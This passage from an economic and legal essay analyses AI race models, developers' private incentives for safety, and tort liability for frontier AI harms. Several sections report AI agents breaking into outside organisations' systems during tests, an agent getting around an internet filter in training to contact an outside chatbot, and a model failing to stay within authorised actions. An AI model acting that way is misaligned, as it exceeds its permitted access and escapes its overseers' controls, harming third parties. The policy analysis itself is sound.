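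In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety knowledge, which carries no risk. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant level of danger at which racing would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual danger, which may rise.

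| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to the speed of both firms, which makes each firm's profit grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing. They would not sign an agreement to slow down even if someone offered to enforce it, and only outsiders would have reason to object to the race.

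In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to do it alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the middle range between 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. The loss is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep the race going if each firm expects the other to race.

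Two chief executives have described their own position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper, quotes them at the World Economic Forum that January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The remarks committed neither company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

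Above the upper limit, a firm gains by slowing even if its rival keeps racing, so a full-speed race between them cannot last. This is the sharpest disagreement with Gan, whose developers keep racing with a 75% probability of catastrophe and would abandon any voluntary pledge to slow down. The difference comes largely from the assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that drops back to the safety level removes all the danger until its rival catches up, because only the most capable system is dangerous, whereas in Gan's model every developer's system is dangerous, so one of three developers can remove only its own third of the danger. Gan's developers also can't punish a rival for breaking a pledge, and Gan acknowledges that letting them respond to each other could change the result.

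In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L* before deployment reveals it, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* at one half, a six-month lag allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. As long as the danger stays below the upper limit, pacing survives up to some maximum lag, beyond which each firm does better by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the lag.

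So information about rivals helps in this model, whereas it hurt in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. A team that makes a single choice uses what it knows about a close rival to decide how much safety to give up. If firms can react later, they can use the information to check that a rival is keeping its side of the bargain, and the prospect of a renewed race discourages cheating. Frontier developers make many decisions over several years, so this model fits them better, though a developer that believed it was months from a decisive lead might treat its next decision as the last one that mattered.

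*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop permanently, but learn that their rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms can keep racing until a disaster, which is then certain. If the delay is short enough, the race always ends, but each firm still prefers to stop second and so goes somewhat further than it would if it could see its rival stop immediately. Distrust also keeps both firms racing if each thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, even when both would have been willing to stop.

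*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also tended to copy their rival's choice from the round before, as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range might. They chose unsafe development less often at the highest level of private risk, but the estimated effects of raising that risk were too uncertain to rule out chance. Players in a game have far less at stake than a company's board, so the experiment supports the direction of the argument but is little guide to the size of the effect in real companies.

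### Does a crowded race make things worse?

In Gan's main case, having more frontier developers increases the danger, which matters because regulators usually welcome competition. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, the share rises to 50% and the risk to 75%, and with four, they rise to 95% and 81%. Each additional developer is another rival to take the prize from, and reduces the fraction of the danger that each developer takes into account.

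In that case, total risk is an average across developers, so adding a developer is assumed to add no danger in itself. Gan also tried the opposite assumption, that each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. Under that assumption, the prize gives each developer a weaker incentive to race as their number grows beyond three, so each may slow down. Total risk still rose with every developer added, up to the five that Gan tried.

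*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that a more crowded race is more dangerous, but for a different reason. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new firm brings its own computing power.

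Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that the first system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. Success is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to anyone else. Winning is then worth −$20 billion on average, and losing is worth −$60 billion. Each firm would rather that nobody built the system, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. This can't happen in Gan's model, because a developer's payoff from a catastrophe is zero, never negative.

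Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the same critical market size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the university where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can invest in more safety as well as more speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. The article also says that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's model supports this only in part, because the competitors' response depends on the prize and achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

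An earlier paper by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), reached a contrary result about the number of competitors. In its model, going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. All competitors end up equally active, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of activity can last. Merging four developers into two would therefore not help in that model, and could make matters worse. Economists disagree so much about the effect of the number of competitors that a regulator has poor grounds for using competition policy to make AI safer.

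Competition can make companies move too slowly as well as too quickly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compared competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. They found that competing firms deploy too early if going first brings a large enough advantage. But a firm may instead hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them, and then too few firms enter. They also found that premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike. The overlap in research and staff among frontier developers may make their systems similar enough that premature deployment is the more likely problem.

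## Do reputation, customers and self-preservation already make developers careful?

Developers in a race have reasons to hurry, but they also have selfish reasons to be careful. If the reasons for care were strong enough, the government would have nothing to correct. The argument is that most of a frontier developer's value lies in profits it hopes to earn in later years, and a bad accident could destroy those without any court getting involved. Suppose a developer expects a profit of $10 billion next year, and its model does $1 billion of damage to its customers. If customers who account for a fifth of that profit leave for the year, the developer loses $2 billion. In the boiler example's terms, its share *s* of the harm is 2, so it has reason to take more than efficient care.

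A developer's executives have personal stakes too, because they own shares and a global catastrophe would harm them and their families along with everyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which suggests that these motives have some influence on what developers do.

They have most force when the victims are the people who pay the developer.

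### Accidents that hurt customers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) surveys why companies take too little care, and separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurers could fill. But he concludes that insurers can add little where customers are the victims, because the market already gives companies much of the incentive they need to be careful.

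A buyer who knows that a $100 power tool causes $10 of injuries on average will treat it as costing $110. If a safe design costs $4 more to make, the seller can charge up to $10 more for it and keep the difference. But this depends on buyers knowing about the danger. Trout reports that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further sellers' care tends to fall below the efficient level. Reputation can make up some of the shortfall, but less in markets with many firms or very similar products.

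Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, are fairly easy for customers to notice. Trout thinks they have slowed the use of AI in areas such as core banking, so a developer that eliminated them would win a lot of business. But a company that builds a model into its own operations can't easily foresee what the model will do there.

### A model provider and its business customers

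*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers how much safety such companies will pay for. In its setup, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear all the costs of accidents. The provider bears none, but it can charge more for a safer model.

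The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then each agency negotiates a fee with it. The agencies next do further safety training of their own, and finally compete for customers. Leaving out the provider's fee, each unit an agency sells costs it

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency's business less well than its own data does. Accidents cost more if *b* is larger, and extra data reduces them faster if β is larger. Perfect training would bring the cost down to *a*.

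An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers move between them, so each agency values its own safety more than the group does. With *m* agencies whose services are similar to a degree γ, between 0 and 1, it values a cut in its accident costs more by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

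With three agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1 and the agencies do some training of their own, each ends up with about 1.5 times the safety data that would maximise their joint profit.

Competition raises safety investment in the model only in this weak sense, because joint profit leaves out what customers gain. When customers' gains are included, Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing agencies always invest too little, and that three invest too much only if γ is above about 0.78. Adding agencies also cuts each one's profits, so each invests less, though still more than the amount that would maximize their joint profit.

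The provider may also underinvest because it captures only part of the value of its safety work. Suppose $3 million of safety work would be worth $1 million to each of five agencies. If the provider can bargain for half of each agency's gain, its fees rise by only $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the work. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests less than would be best for the industry whenever the agencies also do some safety training. If they do none, competition between them can make the provider's work valuable enough to outweigh this effect.

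Tsoy also considered a law that moves part of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider. Safety investment would stay the same, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees. So the assumption that the provider escapes liability matters less than it seems, as long as someone in the supply chain pays for the accident.

That condition fails for most third-party harm. The model includes a stranger's loss only if an agency is fined or its reputation suffers as a result. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk, and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates and that they cost little relative to the agencies' business. The model therefore gives reason to expect private caution about everyday faults like the chatbot's bad advice, but it doesn't apply to a one-time disaster.

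### Accidents that hurt outsiders

Harm to outsiders can drive away a developer's customers. A business whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's server may lose nothing itself, but it might still change supplier for fear that the agent will damage its own files next. But some dangerous models do exactly what their users want. A criminal whose chatbot writes good malware has no reason to complain, and neither do the developer's honest customers.

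Customers have even less to judge by when the risk is a rare disaster. Trout argues that work on preventing such disasters does not reliably give a company a competitive advantage, and that a company under pressure to grow this year will put it off. He cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. These cases fit the argument, but a few examples cannot show how much the industry underinvests.

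A developer's wish to survive could also make it more careful than its legal liability would. A company that goes bankrupt after an accident loses its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout draws here on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because it makes too little money. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than it would if it had only its current assets to lose.

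Suppose a developer's owners would lose $50 billion if it failed, and spending $300 million on safety would lower the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $500 million to them. But if the delay and expense raised the chance of the company failing because it lost investors' support by two points, the owners would lose an expected $1 billion, and the company would not spend the money. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, because they run at a large loss and will struggle to raise money if they fall behind. The argument gets weaker as a developer becomes profitable, since it can then survive a slow year.

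### Safety research that rivals can use

Safety research is partly a public good, and it often has a high fixed cost. A discovery costs the same whether it protects a million users or a billion. Suppose a research programme costs $400 million and would prevent accidents that would otherwise cost four developers $250 million each. None of them will pay for it alone, although together they would come out $600 million ahead.

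In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe an exception in which one party has enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. In the example, a developer with half the market would save $500 million, so it would pay for the programme itself. Splitting the same market among more developers makes that less likely, which is another way a crowded industry could be more dangerous.

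Developers pay for research that improves what they sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. This makes the model safer and more pleasant to use, and Trout notes that developers have refined the technique extensively. But he expects a shortage of exploratory work, such as trying to build AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Such work may fail, and if it succeeds, rivals can copy the idea.

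If a developer keeps its safety discoveries secret to stop rivals benefiting, the rivals' systems will stay more dangerous than they need to be. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it can spread abilities with military uses.

Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. When the examples in the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted more priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The evidence is indirect, because the survey collected opinions about the field's priorities, not data on spending.

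### One company's accident and every company's reputation

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies with no connection to the plant. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout expects a disaster caused by one AI developer to damage the others in the same way.

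Companies have less reason to be careful when they share a reputation than when each has its own. If an accident at one of four equal developers takes $400 billion off the value of the industry, spread evenly, the careless developer loses $100 billion and its rivals together lose $300 billion. The rivals' loss is in addition to the harm to the people injured.

It also gives the rivals a reason to police each other. The American nuclear industry did so after 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, issues report cards and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the companies set up the institute only after a major accident, and it was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke their licences. The case is therefore poor evidence that an industry will police itself before a disaster, or without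 a regulator.

The same motive can lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers who depend on each other's reputations would have a similar reason to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

### Would fear of a shared catastrophe slow a developer down?

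The people who run AI companies could die in a catastrophe too, so it seems that a large enough danger would make them stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth *V*. The developer that goes first keeps most of this, and the follower gets a share *S*. An unsafe system costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

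Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The developer leads whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

In a hypothetical example, deploying costs $10 billion, a safe system is worth $50 billion, and the winner takes everything. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $500 billion.

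| | Expected prize | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of deploying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer goes first | $40 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | −$70 billion |
| Its rival goes first | $0 | $100 billion | $0 | −$100 billion |
| Nobody deploys | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer deploys, since losing $70 billion is better than losing $100 billion. It would deploy for any prize above $12.5 billion, but deploying is better than having no system at all only if the prize is above $137.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each developer $1 trillion, the bottom of the range would stay at $12.5 billion and the top would rise to $262.5 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers race even though they expect to lose money.

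The loss cancels because each developer compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, and its own *D* appears in both. The two developers' losses don't have to be equal, although Tan attributes the cancellation to both sides suffering the same loss. The cancellation does depend on assuming that if one developer holds back, the other will certainly deploy, with the same chance of disaster. This assumption removes the last row of the table from the developer's choices.

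Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q* if the developer holds back. Holding back then costs the developer *q* times $100 billion, so it goes first only if *q* is above 70%. That threshold rises to 85% if a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, and to 97% if it costs $5 trillion. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a developer that has some doubt about what its rival will do. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Whether the AGI race differs this much from nuclear deterrence depends on how sure each developer is that the other won't wait.

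The chance of disaster may also depend on who deploys. If the developer thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, it expects to lose $150 billion by following. It would go first even for a worthless prize, because its expected loss would then be only $110 billion. Tan calls this extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium", and reads public statements by the heads of three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as examples of it. In this case, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. But if the developer believed its rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, it would go first only for a prize above $75 billion. Developers probably hold the first belief more often, since few people start an AI company thinking that someone else will build AI more safely.

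Tan's model also suits countries better than companies, because it assumes the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower got 30% of the prize, the developer in the example would need a prize above about $31 billion to go first, instead of $12.5 billion.

### What did developers give up in 2026?

Tan predicts that a smaller disaster would barely slow the race unless it changed what developers stood to gain or lose. The break-ins of 2026 were a mild test of that prediction, and some developers did slow down.

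OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. A company interested only in speed would not have done this, but the cost was modest. Two weeks would be worth about $300 million in the early-release example, where three months are worth $2 billion. The attack was also public by then, so OpenAI may have acted as much to reassure customers and regulators as to protect strangers.

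A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an agent that had got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If this account is right, the pause is better evidence of private caution than the one in August, because OpenAI was reacting to a near miss. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to summer incidents involving US government websites. If so, OpenAI was reacting to trouble with the US government, which had unusual power over it.

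OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned release is a larger sacrifice than a short break in training. However, the same fault would have hurt customers. A business that lets an agent edit one folder doesn't want it editing the others, so a developer that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision.

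Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped only the activities most closely connected with the problem.

All these decisions came after something had gone wrong. They show that developers will accept some delay once a danger is visible, but efficient care depends mostly on what a company does beforehand, and a company that pauses after an incident may have neglected precautions for years. Judging whether the pauses were long enough would also require an estimate of the harm they prevented.

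A change in Anthropic's rules is better evidence of whether a developer will stop while its rivals carry on. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it plans to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

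The change does not prove that Anthropic became less careful. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the old pledge when doing so became expensive, and its pauses in the summer came after the change. The saviour premium also implies that a company that believed its rivals were more reckless could have dropped the pledge out of concern for the public. But a month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. The two positions together resemble those of a firm in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, which would prefer that everyone slowed down but will not slow down alone.

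## How much could the law make a developer pay today?

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and a developer can give up voluntary caution when it becomes expensive. A court can order a developer to pay for harm, but the amount depends on what victims can prove, and American law leaves many claims by outsiders uncertain. In a large enough disaster, the developer's wealth also limits what it pays, however strong the victims' case is.

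### What a victim must prove

Tort law lets people claim compensation from those who injure them. Each American state has its own version, which judges have mostly made case by case. Tort law applies to frontier developers even without a statute on AI, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that developers who neglect rigorous safety work already face considerable liability.

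To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

A jury usually decides whether the developer's care was reasonable, and other companies' practices carry a lot of weight. If most developers test their models for the ability to help hackers and one does not, the omission is strong evidence that it was careless. This comparison helps a victim of an unusually careless company, but much less so if the race has made every developer careless in the same way. Even then, a jury can find that a whole industry's habits were unreasonable.

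*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts also often treat a breach of a statute meant to prevent the victim's kind of injury as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Victims could therefore use a developer's breach of the frontier safety laws in California, New York or Illinois to help prove negligence, unless the wording of those laws rules this out. They cannot sue under the laws directly, because only each state's attorney general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

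Proving carelessness is expensive because most of the evidence about how a developer trained and tested its model is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan expects victims of egregious behaviour to find enough evidence to get their case to a jury. But the cost of finding it lowers the settlement they can hope for, and may stop some from suing. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says current law has two main faults, the need to prove negligence and a tight limit on punitive damages (damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss).

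A negligence case also tends to focus on precautions, which favors the developer as it favored the boiler's owner. Lawyers can argue that the developer should have run another test or added another safeguard, but they have a much harder time persuading a jury that the developer should never have built the model.

### Could a victim avoid having to prove carelessness?

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. The victim has to prove the defect, for instance by showing that a reasonable, safer design was available or that the warnings were inadequate. In some states, and for some kinds of defect, this liability is strict, so victims would have less need to investigate the developer's conduct.

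It is unclear whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if models are products, he thinks product liability would miss many of the ways a frontier model could hurt outsiders. A developer may use a model internally without selling it, someone may steal it, or the developer may give it away for anyone to download. Product liability would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it happened during a test.

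Courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. They do not assume courts will agree, since judges are reluctant to add new activities. Courts typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable in this way once the dangerous object has left its control, which would exclude a model that customers had downloaded.

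### Causation, misuse and financial loss

A victim who can prove that a developer was careless must still show that the carelessness caused her loss. If a thief would have stolen her bank password with or without the model's help, the developer did not cause the theft. Other companies may also be involved. One may have trained the model further for its own business, another may have connected it to the internet, and each company can blame the others.

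When a criminal misuses a model, the developer's lawyers will say that the criminal caused the harm. Most American courts reject this defence if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Frontier developers publish warnings about misuse and build safeguards against it, so it is hard for them to claim that they could not have foreseen it. However, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey point out that many of these dangers have never materialised, so a court could call them unforeseeable. Courts have sometimes refused to hold gun makers liable even for misuse the makers could foresee, and some states may treat AI developers the same way.

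Which law applies depends partly on where the harm happens, so one failure could bring full liability in some states and none in others. Suppose criminals use a model to do $500 billion of damage, spread evenly over the 50 states. If courts in 20 states allow suits over misuse, the developer owes at most $200 billion. If juries in half of those states decide that the developer took reasonable care, it owes $100 billion.

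The least obvious of the three obstacles is that the general duty of care, which protects bodies and property, covers purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. A human salesman would owe the customer compensation, and his employer usually would too. But the AI agent cannot owe anything because it is not a legal person, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss, so the customer may recover nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black-hole problem" and wants judges to widen the duty of care to fix it.

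The 2026 break-ins may fall into the same gap. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that escaped from a developer's test and damaged millions of machines, and thought the developer would plausibly be liable. OpenAI's agents also reached outside systems from a test, but Hugging Face's known losses were mostly the time and money it spent investigating. A court would have to decide whether intruding into a server damages property or causes only a financial loss. Hugging Face chose not to sue, so no court has had to decide this in its case.

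OpenAI could not defend itself against a claim in California by arguing that its agents had acted on their own, because a 2025 statute bars all defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

### Can liability make a developer less careful?

Negligence law can discourage developers from investigating dangers and recording what they find, because a future victim can use those records to show that the company foresaw the harm. OpenAI's search of its records for other intrusions could produce such evidence. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially disturbing because society relies on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own systems. He concludes that regulation is needed alongside liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks,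 or could treat such work as evidence of reasonable care.

Lawsuits can also lead companies to pay more than they owe. A disaster affecting many states would bring many expensive suits under different rules, and a developer might settle rather than risk a ruinous verdict, even where it had a good defence. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey therefore think that legal uncertainty could make some developers too cautious, while others ignore the danger of being sued. But judges sometimes limit a defendant's liability when they consider the total enormous or indeterminate, so they may reduce what a developer owes after a very large disaster.

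### What courts have decided so far

The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot service after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used it. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, allowing claims for negligence and product liability to go ahead. Ramakrishnan treats the ruling as the first on whether product liability can apply to an AI model. However, it decided only that the claims could proceed, and it does not bind other courts.

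In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with four related ones, so no jury reached a verdict on the claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues had expected settlements to slow the law's development, because parties settle most viable tort claims and the rest can take years or even decades. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, has a project on civil liability for AI, through which it aims to give courts principles to use in the meantime.

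Several suits against OpenAI are pending. One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself. A bank filed another in December 2025, alleging that the chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. The second case is closer to the problem of third-party harm, since the mother was not the one using the chatbot. But it has an identifiable victim and a written record of what the model said, and a suit over an AI-assisted cyberattack would seldom have either.

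### Bills that would widen liability

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. It would settle much of the dispute over whether software is a product. The bill has not become law and will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, so its sponsors may soon have to reintroduce it.

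Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader draft bill in March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The claims would cover financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, which would close much of the gap that Ramakrishnan describes. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not need to prove that a better design existed.

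House Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as draft legislation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That aim fits the market failure argument better than a bill for dissatisfied customers would.

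Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven bills from a bipartisan package cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

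### A bill that would shield developers

By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer's model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

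A developer would owe nothing for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer would write the protocol itself and could black out trade secrets. Alternatively, it could qualify for this protection by having a similar protocol and either accepting the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

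The bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in the cases where victims lose most. If a developer carelessly let an AI agent escape and the agent committed crimes that destroyed $900 million of property, the shield would not apply, and the developer could owe the full amount. If the crimes destroyed $1.1 billion, the developer could owe nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in 2024 that even a shield with conditions weakens the incentive to do more than the conditions require.

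OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description fits how the bill would treat merely careless developers, but it overstates the bill's overall effect because reckless developers would stay liable. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's record for SB 3444.

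The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced in the Illinois General Assembly a day after SB 3444, would widen liability by setting out product liability claims against AI developers for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties.

### Europe dropped one liability law and kept another

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their cases. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of its legal duties caused the harm, and order the developer to disclose data about the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because it expected no agreement among member states, according to AI Standard of Care, an online guide. Victims must therefore rely on national law to prove a developer's fault.

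The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies place on the market after that date. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

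The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It excludes purely financial loss and property used only for work. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also applies to products on the market, so a model that caused damage during internal testing would probably fall outside it.

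### When the harm is larger than the company

Even under perfect liability rules, a developer cannot pay more money than it has. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. As Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and a developer that spends *x* billion dollars on care faces an accident probability of 0.02*e*^(−*x*). With no spending the probability is 2%, and each further billion cuts it by about 63%. Society's total cost, in billions, is

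*x* + 500 × 0.02*e*^(−*x*) = *x* + 10*e*^(−*x*)

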